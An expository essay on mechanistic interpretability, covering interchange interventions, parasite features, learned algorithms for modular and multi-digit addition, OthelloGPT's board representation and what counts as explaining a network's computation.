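Simple maps can also leave more than one candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks that only the first input is 1 or that only the second is.

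| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the second | Only the first | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues searched for ways to match each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in the trained network, with different ranges of activation standing for 0 and 1. They found 159 matches with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

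For some networks, we can answer the question. The two networks below each compute the XOR of inputs a and b with a single layer of two neurons. We read a positive output as 1 and any other output as 0.

- Network G has g₁ = ReLU(a + b) and g₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs g₁ − 2g₂.
- Network H has h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a), and outputs h₁ + h₂.

Network G matches the first algorithm perfectly. "At least one" is 1 when g₁ is positive, and "not both" is 1 when g₂ is 0. G can't match the second algorithm, because its activations are the same for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Network H matches the second algorithm, with one neuron for each variable, but it can't match the first, because its activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A trained network with spare neurons may have different activations for the two inputs in each pair, and then both algorithms could match it.

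Researchers sometimes begin with a *circuit* rather than an algorithm. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour, and once they find one, they try to interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues tested this approach on the same XOR network. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron's activity, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

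Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 when the search started with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started with circuits. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. This would be expected if much of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

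These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations. A network with spare neurons could easily contain several copies of one algorithm. Their circuit test also measures what a part of the network can do by itself, which may differ from what it contributes to the whole.

The more important result here is that two different algorithms both scored 100%. Their predictions don't contradict each other, because setting "not both" to 0 and setting "only the first" to 0 are different operations on the neurons, and the network responds to each as the relevant algorithm predicts. Chalmers had already accepted that one system can implement several automata. But a perfect score isn't enough to support the claim that one of these algorithms is *the* way the network computes XOR.

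### Inputs that always vary together

The choice of test inputs can create the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose the network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs is tested only on cats with pointed ears and slitted pupils and dogs with floppy ears and round pupils. One neuron is 1 for pointed ears and another is 1 for slitted pupils. The network outputs "cat" if their sum is above 1.5, so it requires both features.

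An algorithm that looks only at the ears scores 100% if we match its one variable to the pair of neurons. Every interchange then replaces both neurons, so the network's answer always follows the source picture, as the algorithm predicts. An algorithm that looks only at the pupils also scores 100%, and so does one that requires both features. But the three algorithms disagree about a cat with folded ears, which only the pupil rule labels "cat".

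We can do better by replacing one neuron at a time. If we take the ear neuron's value from a cat and put it into a run on a dog, the network still outputs "dog". An ear rule matched to that neuron alone predicts "cat", so it fails the test. But we have put the network into a state that none of the pictures produces, with pointed ears and round pupils, and its response may depend on weights that training never had reason to adjust. We need such states to separate features that always vary together, but they may show us behaviour that never occurs in use. A picture of a cat with folded ears would separate ear shape from pupil shape without this problem, but researchers can't always find such an input.

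### Interventions through an unused path

A rotation has too little freedom to store a large table of answers, but it can still give a misleading match. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this happens in a 2024 paper on "interpretability illusions". *Parasite Features* explains that these illusions combine two directions in activation space. Activations along one direction differ between inputs but don't affect the output. The other direction can affect the output, but activations along it don't differ between inputs in ordinary runs.

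A network with three neurons is enough to show the effect. Its input is a number x, its neurons are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ adds nothing to it in ordinary runs, so the network copies x to the output through h₃ alone.

We take x = 3 as the base and x = 7 as the source, which gives the activations (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Then we rotate the axes so that one of them points halfway between h₁ and h₂, and replace the base's coordinate on that axis with the source's. This raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each, so the activations become (5, 2, 3). The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if we had replaced x itself. This happens for any two inputs. The test therefore gives a perfect score to the claim that the network stores x along this axis, even though the axis doesn't involve h₃, the only neuron that carries x to the output.

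Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't wrong just because it changes activations that have no effect on the output. Suppose a network holds x in two neurons and its later layers use only the second. The natural way to replace x with another number changes both neurons, which isn't misleading. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling the network.

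The reply is right about the network with two copies of x. But the intervention on the three-neuron network is flawed for a different reason. It works through h₂, a neuron that is idle in every ordinary run. The intervention lets us control the output, but it doesn't show how the network copies x, which is what we wanted to know. The network doesn't need h₁ or h₂, since every answer stays the same when we set both to 0.

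### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with the earlier theorem, describes a more general version of the problem. This version requires a *discriminative direction*, along which the activations form two groups according to some property of the input, and a *steering direction*, along which pushing the activations changes the output predictably. The network may use both directions in ordinary runs, for unrelated purposes. A *parasite feature* arises when the alignment map uses a difference along the discriminative direction to push the activations along the steering direction, although the network itself doesn't connect the two.

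The paper's first example uses the fact that English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender. A competent model therefore continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and that has no connection to anything later. The model's outputs stay the same. But the model already has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and a map can link the new neuron to that direction. Replacing a masculine subject's value with a feminine one then changes "is" to "are", as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs. The extra neuron isn't necessary in real models, since they often represent gender anyway.

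A theorem in the paper shows that a reversible linear map can always make such a link if the two groups are clearly separated along the discriminative direction, the steering direction reliably controls the output, and the two directions are not parallel. Reversible linear maps can stretch and shear the activations as well as rotate them.

The last condition is about sizes, and it is simplest when the directions are perpendicular. The map then takes the difference between the source and the base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor λ, and moves the base by that amount along the steering direction. λ must be large enough for a difference between the groups to change the output every time, but small enough that a difference within a group never does. This is possible if there is a λ such that

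(m + t) / 2d < λ < g / s.

Here d is a positive number such that every member of one group lies above d and every member of the other lies below −d, and s is the largest difference between two members of the same group. The output is plural when the steering coordinate is above t and singular when it is below −t. In ordinary runs, m is the largest absolute value of that coordinate, and g is the closest that any run comes to a threshold.

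Suppose the gender coordinate is between −1.05 and −0.95 for masculine subjects and between 0.95 and 1.05 for feminine ones. We can take d = 0.9 and s = 0.1. The verb's thresholds are 1 and −1, and since all the subjects are singular, the steering coordinate is always between −3.2 and −2.8. That makes t = 1, m = 3.2 and g = 1.8, so any λ between about 2.3 and 18 works. With λ = 5, replacing a gender coordinate of −1 with +1 moves the steering coordinate from −3 to 7, and the verb becomes plural. Replacing one masculine value with another moves the steering coordinate by at most 0.5, and the verb stays singular.

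A rotation can't multiply differences in this way. The corresponding theorem for rotations requires the groups to be much further apart, with d greater than m + t, which is 4.2 in this example.

In practice, adding a small step to a rotation was enough to make gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights. The maps first rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They had a stronger effect than rotations alone in both Pythia-1b and Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone had about as much effect as the more flexible maps, so the problem may not be limited to maps that can stretch the activations.

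Another experiment used short reviews, such as one that calls a breakfast impressive and rewarding. A model should use the adjectives to judge whether such a review is positive. The researchers found a map that made the judgement depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On new reviews, switching the topic made the intended answer, on average, 37 times more probable relative to the other answer. The match was less clean than in the theorem's ideal case, because replacing one food with another also had an effect.

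Nobody is likely to believe that language models make English verbs agree with gender, and the models' ordinary outputs would contradict the claim. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead researchers when the proposed variable is plausible and the model already gives the right answers.

### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. In a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers proposed that the model might use the column method. Rotations could not locate a carry, but the slightly more flexible maps in *Parasite Features* could. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Replacing the base's supposed carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. In layer 20, interventions like this gave the predicted answer at least 96.6%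 of the time on sums not used to train the map.

On the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the model carries. The researchers then moved the activations to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map had picked out, and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answers rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular one. In ordinary runs, both groups of sums were in a middle region where the answer didn't change. In a similar plot for the real rule that verbs agree with their subjects in number, singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region that produces plural ones.

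They also trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. No reasonable method of addition adds 7 when the last digits total 10 or more, so the maps must have created those connections. Success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence of a real carry. These results don't quite prove that the connection to 10 is also artificial, because a flexible map might be able to redirect a real carry too.

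The estimating adder never carries, but it could pass the same test. It has an estimate of the total and the last digits of both numbers, which are enough to tell whether the column method would carry. A map could lower the estimate by 10 whenever an interchange replaces last digits that would carry with ones that would not. For 27 + 64, the estimate is 25 + 65 = 90 and the last digit is 1. If the estimate is lowered to 80, the nearest number ending in 1 is 81, which is what the column method gives without the carry.

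Finally, the researchers removed the whole plane from the model's activations in layer 20. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, or about three extra errors in every thousand sums. When they removed random planes from the same layer instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of ±0.13 points between planes. If the model had depended on this plane to carry, removing it should have spoiled many of the sums that need a carry, which are 45% of all two-digit sums. The small drop is strong evidence that the plane isn't essential for addition, though it was slightly larger than the variation between random planes, so the plane may make a small contribution.

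The high accuracy after the plane was removed is weaker evidence that the model doesn't normally use the plane. *Parasite Features* cites studies in which language models compensated for missing components. The model might likewise have used the plane until it was removed, when other parts took over. Accuracy would also have stayed high if the layer held a second copy of the carry elsewhere, or if the carry had already affected the answer before layer 20. Even if this plane plays no part in addition, the model could still represent a carry in some other form that a linear map can't find.

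## What trained networks have been found to compute

A high score on one intervention test can mislead, so the best-supported claims about learned algorithms rest on several kinds of evidence. This evidence is easiest to gather in a small network trained on a single task, where researchers can run the network on every input and inspect every weight.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Modular addition became the standard example of a learned algorithm when Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add with modulus 113 and worked out its method (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The network had one layer with 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

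The method turns numbers into angles. For 8 + 6 on a clock, it goes as follows.

1. Give each number an angle, at 30° per hour, and represent it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 8 is at 240°, so its cosine is −0.5 and its sine is −0.87. The number 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0.
2. Combine these values with the school formulas for the sum of two angles. The new cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the new sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. They belong to 60°, which is the angle for 2.
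3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 are close behind with 0.87.
4. Repeat the procedure with a different angle per hour, such as 150°, and add the scores.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
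| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second set of angles increases the correct answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. With modulus 113 the extra sets matter more, because any single set gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five sets, with angles per step of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

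Nanda and colleagues had several reasons to think that the network worked this way. If it did, its output scores should be a sum of five cosine waves. There are 113³ = 1,442,897 of these scores, one for each possible answer to each pair, and a formula with only five adjustable numbers accounted for 95% of their variation. The neurons' activations also contained the cosine and sine of the summed angle for each of the five waves, and the weights leading to the output used just those ten quantities. Deleting any one of the five waves from the output raised the network's error considerably, while deleting everything except the five waves lowered it by 70%.

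This is much better evidence than a high score from a flexible alignment map, because five adjustable numbers are too few to store a table of answers, and the deletions show that the network depends on these waves in ordinary runs.

### From stored answers to a general method

The network at first memorised answers instead of using this method. It soon got all its training pairs right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed improvement *grokking*.

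Nanda and colleagues found that training went through three stages, although accuracy alone suggests that the network switched methods suddenly. They deleted the five waves at different points in training and measured the error on the training pairs. A stored table hardly depends on those waves, so deleting them should do little harm while the network relies on memory.

- **Up to pass 1,400**, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five waves.
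- **From 1,400 to 9,400**, deleting the waves did more and more harm, so the network was relying on them more. Its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000**, the network lost its stored answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

Weight decay, a part of training that keeps pulling weights towards zero, pushed the network to change. The circular method needs smaller weights than the table, and networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a partial table and a partly built general method, so neither "it memorises" nor "it adds on a circle" would have described it adequately. Its test accuracy barely reflected the general method during this period.

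*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a simpler network, with modulus 23, in more detail. The network first memorised pairs whose mirror image was also in the training data, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image fell to zero. It then memorised those pairs too, and afterwards generalised in two stages. In the first, each neuron came to specialise in one wave while the network kept reducing its error. In the second, accuracy on new pairs slowly rose close to perfect, mainly because of weight decay.

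They also explain that each neuron contributes the right signal plus a good deal of noise, which mostly cancels across many neurons. In an idealised version of the network, two errors remain. For 8 + 6, the correct answer, 14, gets the largest boost, but 16 (twice 8) and 12 (twice 6) each get half as much. The network still answers 14 because it picks the number with the highest score.

In a test that supports this account, He and colleagues replaced the neurons' ReLU function in a trained network with other functions. Squaring or taking the absolute value left the accuracy at 100%, but cubing reduced it to 3.6%, slightly below chance. These results match what their analysis predicts, since in that analysis the method needs only the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

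### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can apparently learn different methods for this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 6, at 240° and 180°, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2.

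The Clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, whereas the Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily. But the Pizza has trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, as 10 and 4 are on a clock face, because their midpoint is then the centre, which has no direction. With the modulus of 59 that the researchers used, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network that uses the Pizza should therefore be less confident for some differences between the two numbers than for others, while the confidence of one that uses the Clock should not depend on the difference.

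Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that differed in their *attention*, the part that moves information between tokens. In the ordinary transformer, the amount moved depends on the tokens, which gives the network a way to multiply, while the other keeps that amount constant. Both networks learned the task. The researchers measured how much each network's confidence depended on the difference between the inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock's.

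Varying the strength of attention produced a sharp transition between the two methods, though some networks seemed to combine them. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. These networks compute the same function and learned it from the same kind of data, so they are a real counterpart to the three imaginary adders.

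Later analyses have changed parts of this account. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained that a Pizza network's neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons for each wave narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. The sets are approximate, because a wave rarely fits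 the modulus exactly.

In networks of several designs, the number of waves grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. In networks without attention, the researchers replaced every neuron's input with a simple sum of waves, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues (2023) described it, does not occur naturally. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from the earlier study and examined the inputs to the neurons that belong to one wave. In both networks these inputs formed the same flat disc, and two coordinates captured more than 99% of their variation. The Pizza's first step, adding the two numbers' positions on a circle, produces a disc like this. Hundreds of other trained networks gave similar results.

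This makes it doubtful that attention multiplies the inputs in the way the Clock requires, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs remain. As with Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends on what counts as a single step. On a coarse description, both networks place the numbers on circles, combine them, and use several waves to select the answer. This description has held up in later analyses, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in an image generator when the numbers were pictures. Researchers still dispute exactly how a network combines the numbers.

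A network can also look disorderly because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every wave, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that only a few waves remain if we first arrange the numbers as powers of a single number. With modulus 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply them we add the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. This matches 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves 1 when divided by 7. The network therefore turns multiplication into addition and adds on a circle. The arrangement comes from number theory rather than a search, so it can't contain a table of answers as a trained alignment map can. Failing to find a simple algorithm under one description is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

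### Heuristics, helices and parallel paths

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and there are at least three accounts of how they do it.

Nikankin and colleagues attribute arithmetic in four models, with between 6 and 70 billion weights, to many simple rules. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough for most of the model's performance on a given operation. Many of these neurons responded to recognisable patterns. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within some interval. No single rule gives the answer, but the right answer satisfies more of the rules than other candidates do.

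The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule, but they had chosen the types of rule after inspecting the neurons, and they counted a 60% overlap as a match. The experiments in which they switched off neurons are more convincing. Switching off the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy from 95% to about 66% on the problems that the rule covered, and reduced it less on other problems. Switching off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B left almost no correct answers. Unlike in the small networks that grokked, the rules developed gradually over that model's training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

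Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but began with how the models represent numbers. The representation combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a generalised helix.

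To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed one number in a problem, ran a model on it, and replaced that number's activations with the ones the helix formula gives for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they restored the original activations themselves and 3.09 when they used a polynomial formula of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix worked less well than a standard statistical summary of the activations, so the models may represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

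In GPT-J, a few attention components copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock. Their evidence for the helices is strong, but a helix for the sum doesn't by itself show that the model rotated one number's angle by the other's, because the Pizza or a table of last digits could also produce it.

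Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it added 36 and 59, though, the model describes the column method with a carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. That is plausible, because predicting explanations and predicting totals are separate tasks in training, and nothing requires the explanation to match the process. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm produced its answer, though it may describe quite well what the model would do if it wrote out the steps.

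### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts are more compatible than they first appear. On the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly inaccurate angle gives a good estimate of 36 + 59 but may confuse 95 with 94 or 96. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, which makes the last digit clear but doesn't distinguish 95 from 85. Together the circles contain the information used by the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for rough size and one for the last digit. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is then part of the first path, and a neuron that responds to a particular last digit is part of the second. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found a similar division, with slow waves used for an answer's size and fast waves for modular arithmetic.

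The main disagreement is whether the parts amount to one general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a role, but only as part of a larger mixture of rules. Yet the modular addition networks show that a mixture of rough rules can be a general method, since each neuron is unreliable alone but together they add correctly. Finding rough rules in single neurons therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a general method. A better test is whether the rules together cover all the inputs evenly. In GPT-J they don't, since it gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98.0%, so the case for a single procedure is stronger for that model.

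We could test this further by moving the angle for 3 halfway to the angle for 4, and then adding 4. A model that rotates should produce an angle halfway between those for 7 and 8, while a model that uses a table of last digits has no entry for the new value and might produce the angle for either 7 or 8. We should interpret the result cautiously, because no ordinary input produces the halfway state.

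None of these accounts requires an explicit carry for two-digit sums, which is consistent with the failure to find one in Llama 3.1 8B. Longer sums may be different. *Close enough?* reports that in sums of about ten digits, wrong digits tend to be off by one, and that in one model of these errors, they come from noise in an internal carry signal.

As with the Clock and the Pizza, the task alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. How the network receives numbers also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes networks trained only on addition. If a long number is split into several tokens, the network has to find each part of the total modulo 1,000, and it develops circles. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser determines whether circles appear.

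A 2026 result suggests that at least part of the mechanism is general. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama 3.1 8B uses its ordinary addition for months, days and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, whereas a small network trained on modular addition would compute 2 directly. The study traced the addition to 28 neurons that serve all three subjects. Many separate rules for each kind of question would not produce this overlap, though the result doesn't show that the shared part works for every pair of numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a similar finding about word problems, where models first represent the operation abstractly and then carry it out.

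All the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may add differently.

### A board inside a game-playing model

In an addition task, a network only has to produce the correct answer. For other tasks, researchers have asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the structure behind its data. The best-known case is the board game Othello, in which a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

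OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that it learned only from 20 million lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. It still predicts legal moves almost perfectly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested it and found that its top-ranked move was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions.

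Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built the model in 2022, looked for the board with *probes*, small programs trained to read a property from a network's activations. The probes recovered the state of most squares. But they were themselves small neural networks, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they might have worked out the board from the moves instead of finding it in the activations. The same problem can arise with a flexible alignment map.

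Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's activations. The probe succeeded, but it might have been working out the board itself. Two results made this much less likely. When the researchers changed a disc in the model's internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found in 2023 that a linear probe was enough if it labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

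*How High Is 0.6?* also compared the linear probe with a baseline that ignores all turning of discs. This baseline predicts much of the board, because the moves alone determine which squares are occupied. The probe was right for 99% of squares, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The activations therefore contain the results of nearly all the turning, which is the difficult part of working out the board.

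This is strong evidence that the model tracks the board, but it doesn't show how. According to Nikankin and colleagues, another group found in 2024 that the model predicts legal moves using many heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then choosing legal moves from it. The paper also reports a search for neurons that follow particular rules within this procedure. As with arithmetic addition, both descriptions can be right if many local rules update the board.

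*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has settled on defining a *world model* as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. OthelloGPT has a world model in this sense. But the definition is about what the network represents, so a network could satisfy it without following the game's rules in any general form.

### Shortcuts for automata

An automaton updates its state with each symbol it reads. A transformer can't carry out these updates one by one in a single forward pass if the input has more symbols than the network has layers. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers with few layers can still imitate automata over long inputs, using what they called *shortcuts*.

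Suppose an automaton reads a string of 0s and 1s and switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Instead of tracking the state one symbol at a time, a network can work out the effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. An input of eight symbols then takes three rounds instead of eight steps. This works for any automaton with finitely many states. For the even-odd automaton, a shorter method is to count the 1s and check whether the total is even.

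These shortcuts are algorithms that give the right answer for every input up to the length they are built for, but training may produce only part of one. In a random string of 40 symbols, the number of 1s is between 10 and 30 more than 99.9% of the time. A network that had learned only which totals in this range are even would answer almost all random strings correctly, but it could fail on a string with 35 ones. Liu and colleagues found that trained networks did well on inputs like their training data but worse on longer strings and on strings with unusual proportions of 1s. In this case, a more varied test can reveal the limited method without examining the network's internals.

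### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In physics, a rule that predicts well may still be less general than the law behind it. Kepler's laws describe the shapes and timing of planetary orbits. Newton's laws explain these orbits by a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, and they also cover falling objects and the paths of rockets.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this contrast in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately, and then tested whether it had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics. They looked at how it extrapolates rather than searching its activations. To do this, they fine-tuned it on a few examples to output the force on a planet. A model that already based its predictions on forces should learn this easily and apply it correctly to new cases.

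The model predicted the gravitational force poorly, and when the researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason remained unclear.

Unlike interchange interventions, the test needs no alignment map, so it can't find a force that the map has supplied. But a negative result is ambiguous, because the model might contain something like the force in a form that brief fine-tuning failed to connect to the output. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the test measures what the model readily learns next, which is only indirect evidence of what it was computing before.

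The most natural reading is still that the model predicts orbits without computing forces. A planet's next position follows from the shape and timing of its orbit, so a network trained on orbits does not need to learn the force law. If it uses a method like Kepler's, it implements a good algorithm for predicting orbits. Its predictions would differ from those of a force-based method if a passing star disturbed a planet, because the force law would still apply but the old ellipse would not.

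## What an explanation of a network should describe

A network such as the one that predicts orbits without computing forces can be described accurately in several ways. The least detailed description is the function the network computes, which pairs each path with a predicted next position. This is enough for someone who only wants predictions for paths like those already tested, but two networks with the same outputs share this description even if they compute those outputs differently.

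A description of the algorithm includes intermediate steps, such as computing the shape of a planet's orbit and then moving the planet along it. Whether a network matches an algorithm can depend on which inputs we try and which alignment map we allow, so a complete description specifies both.

Some networks may have no algorithm much shorter than the network itself. We can still describe the mechanism by listing every weight and the calculations that use it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself in this sense, though not a very useful one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers who have such a list to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body. They use *explanatory optimism* for the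 conjecture that people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. They offer no argument for it, but think interpretability research depends on it.

We can also describe how a network tends to generalise and learn. Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the orbit network to output forces. Networks that now produce the same outputs may generalise and learn quite differently, just as practice on one sum can correct 155 answers in a damaged column adder but only one in a stored-answer adder.

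### True claims that explain little

Geiger and colleagues distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains much. They use a loose standard for implementation and are inclined to accept a match under any reversible redescription of the network's states.

Their reason comes from a theory that to explain something is to identify what makes a difference to it, so that we can say what would have happened otherwise. Even a contrived alignment map meets this standard, because it gives us an operation on the network for every change to a variable of the algorithm. They therefore accept the theorem that such maps let almost any network match almost any algorithm, and suggest that we could use its proof as a recipe for controlling networks. They compare this theorem to ones stating that an agent with certain behaviour must have a corresponding internal structure,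 which people usually welcome even though those theorems don't restrict the map either.

Geiger and colleagues think we could hardly ask for more than this if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one time. But we almost always want more. We observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know about the rest, and for a task such as summarising texts, nobody can list all the cases. We may also want to know what the network will do after further training.

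Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. Suppose she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements. She should then also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down, because she only has to replace the faces with arrows in one step. If she fails, we would conclude that this step represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

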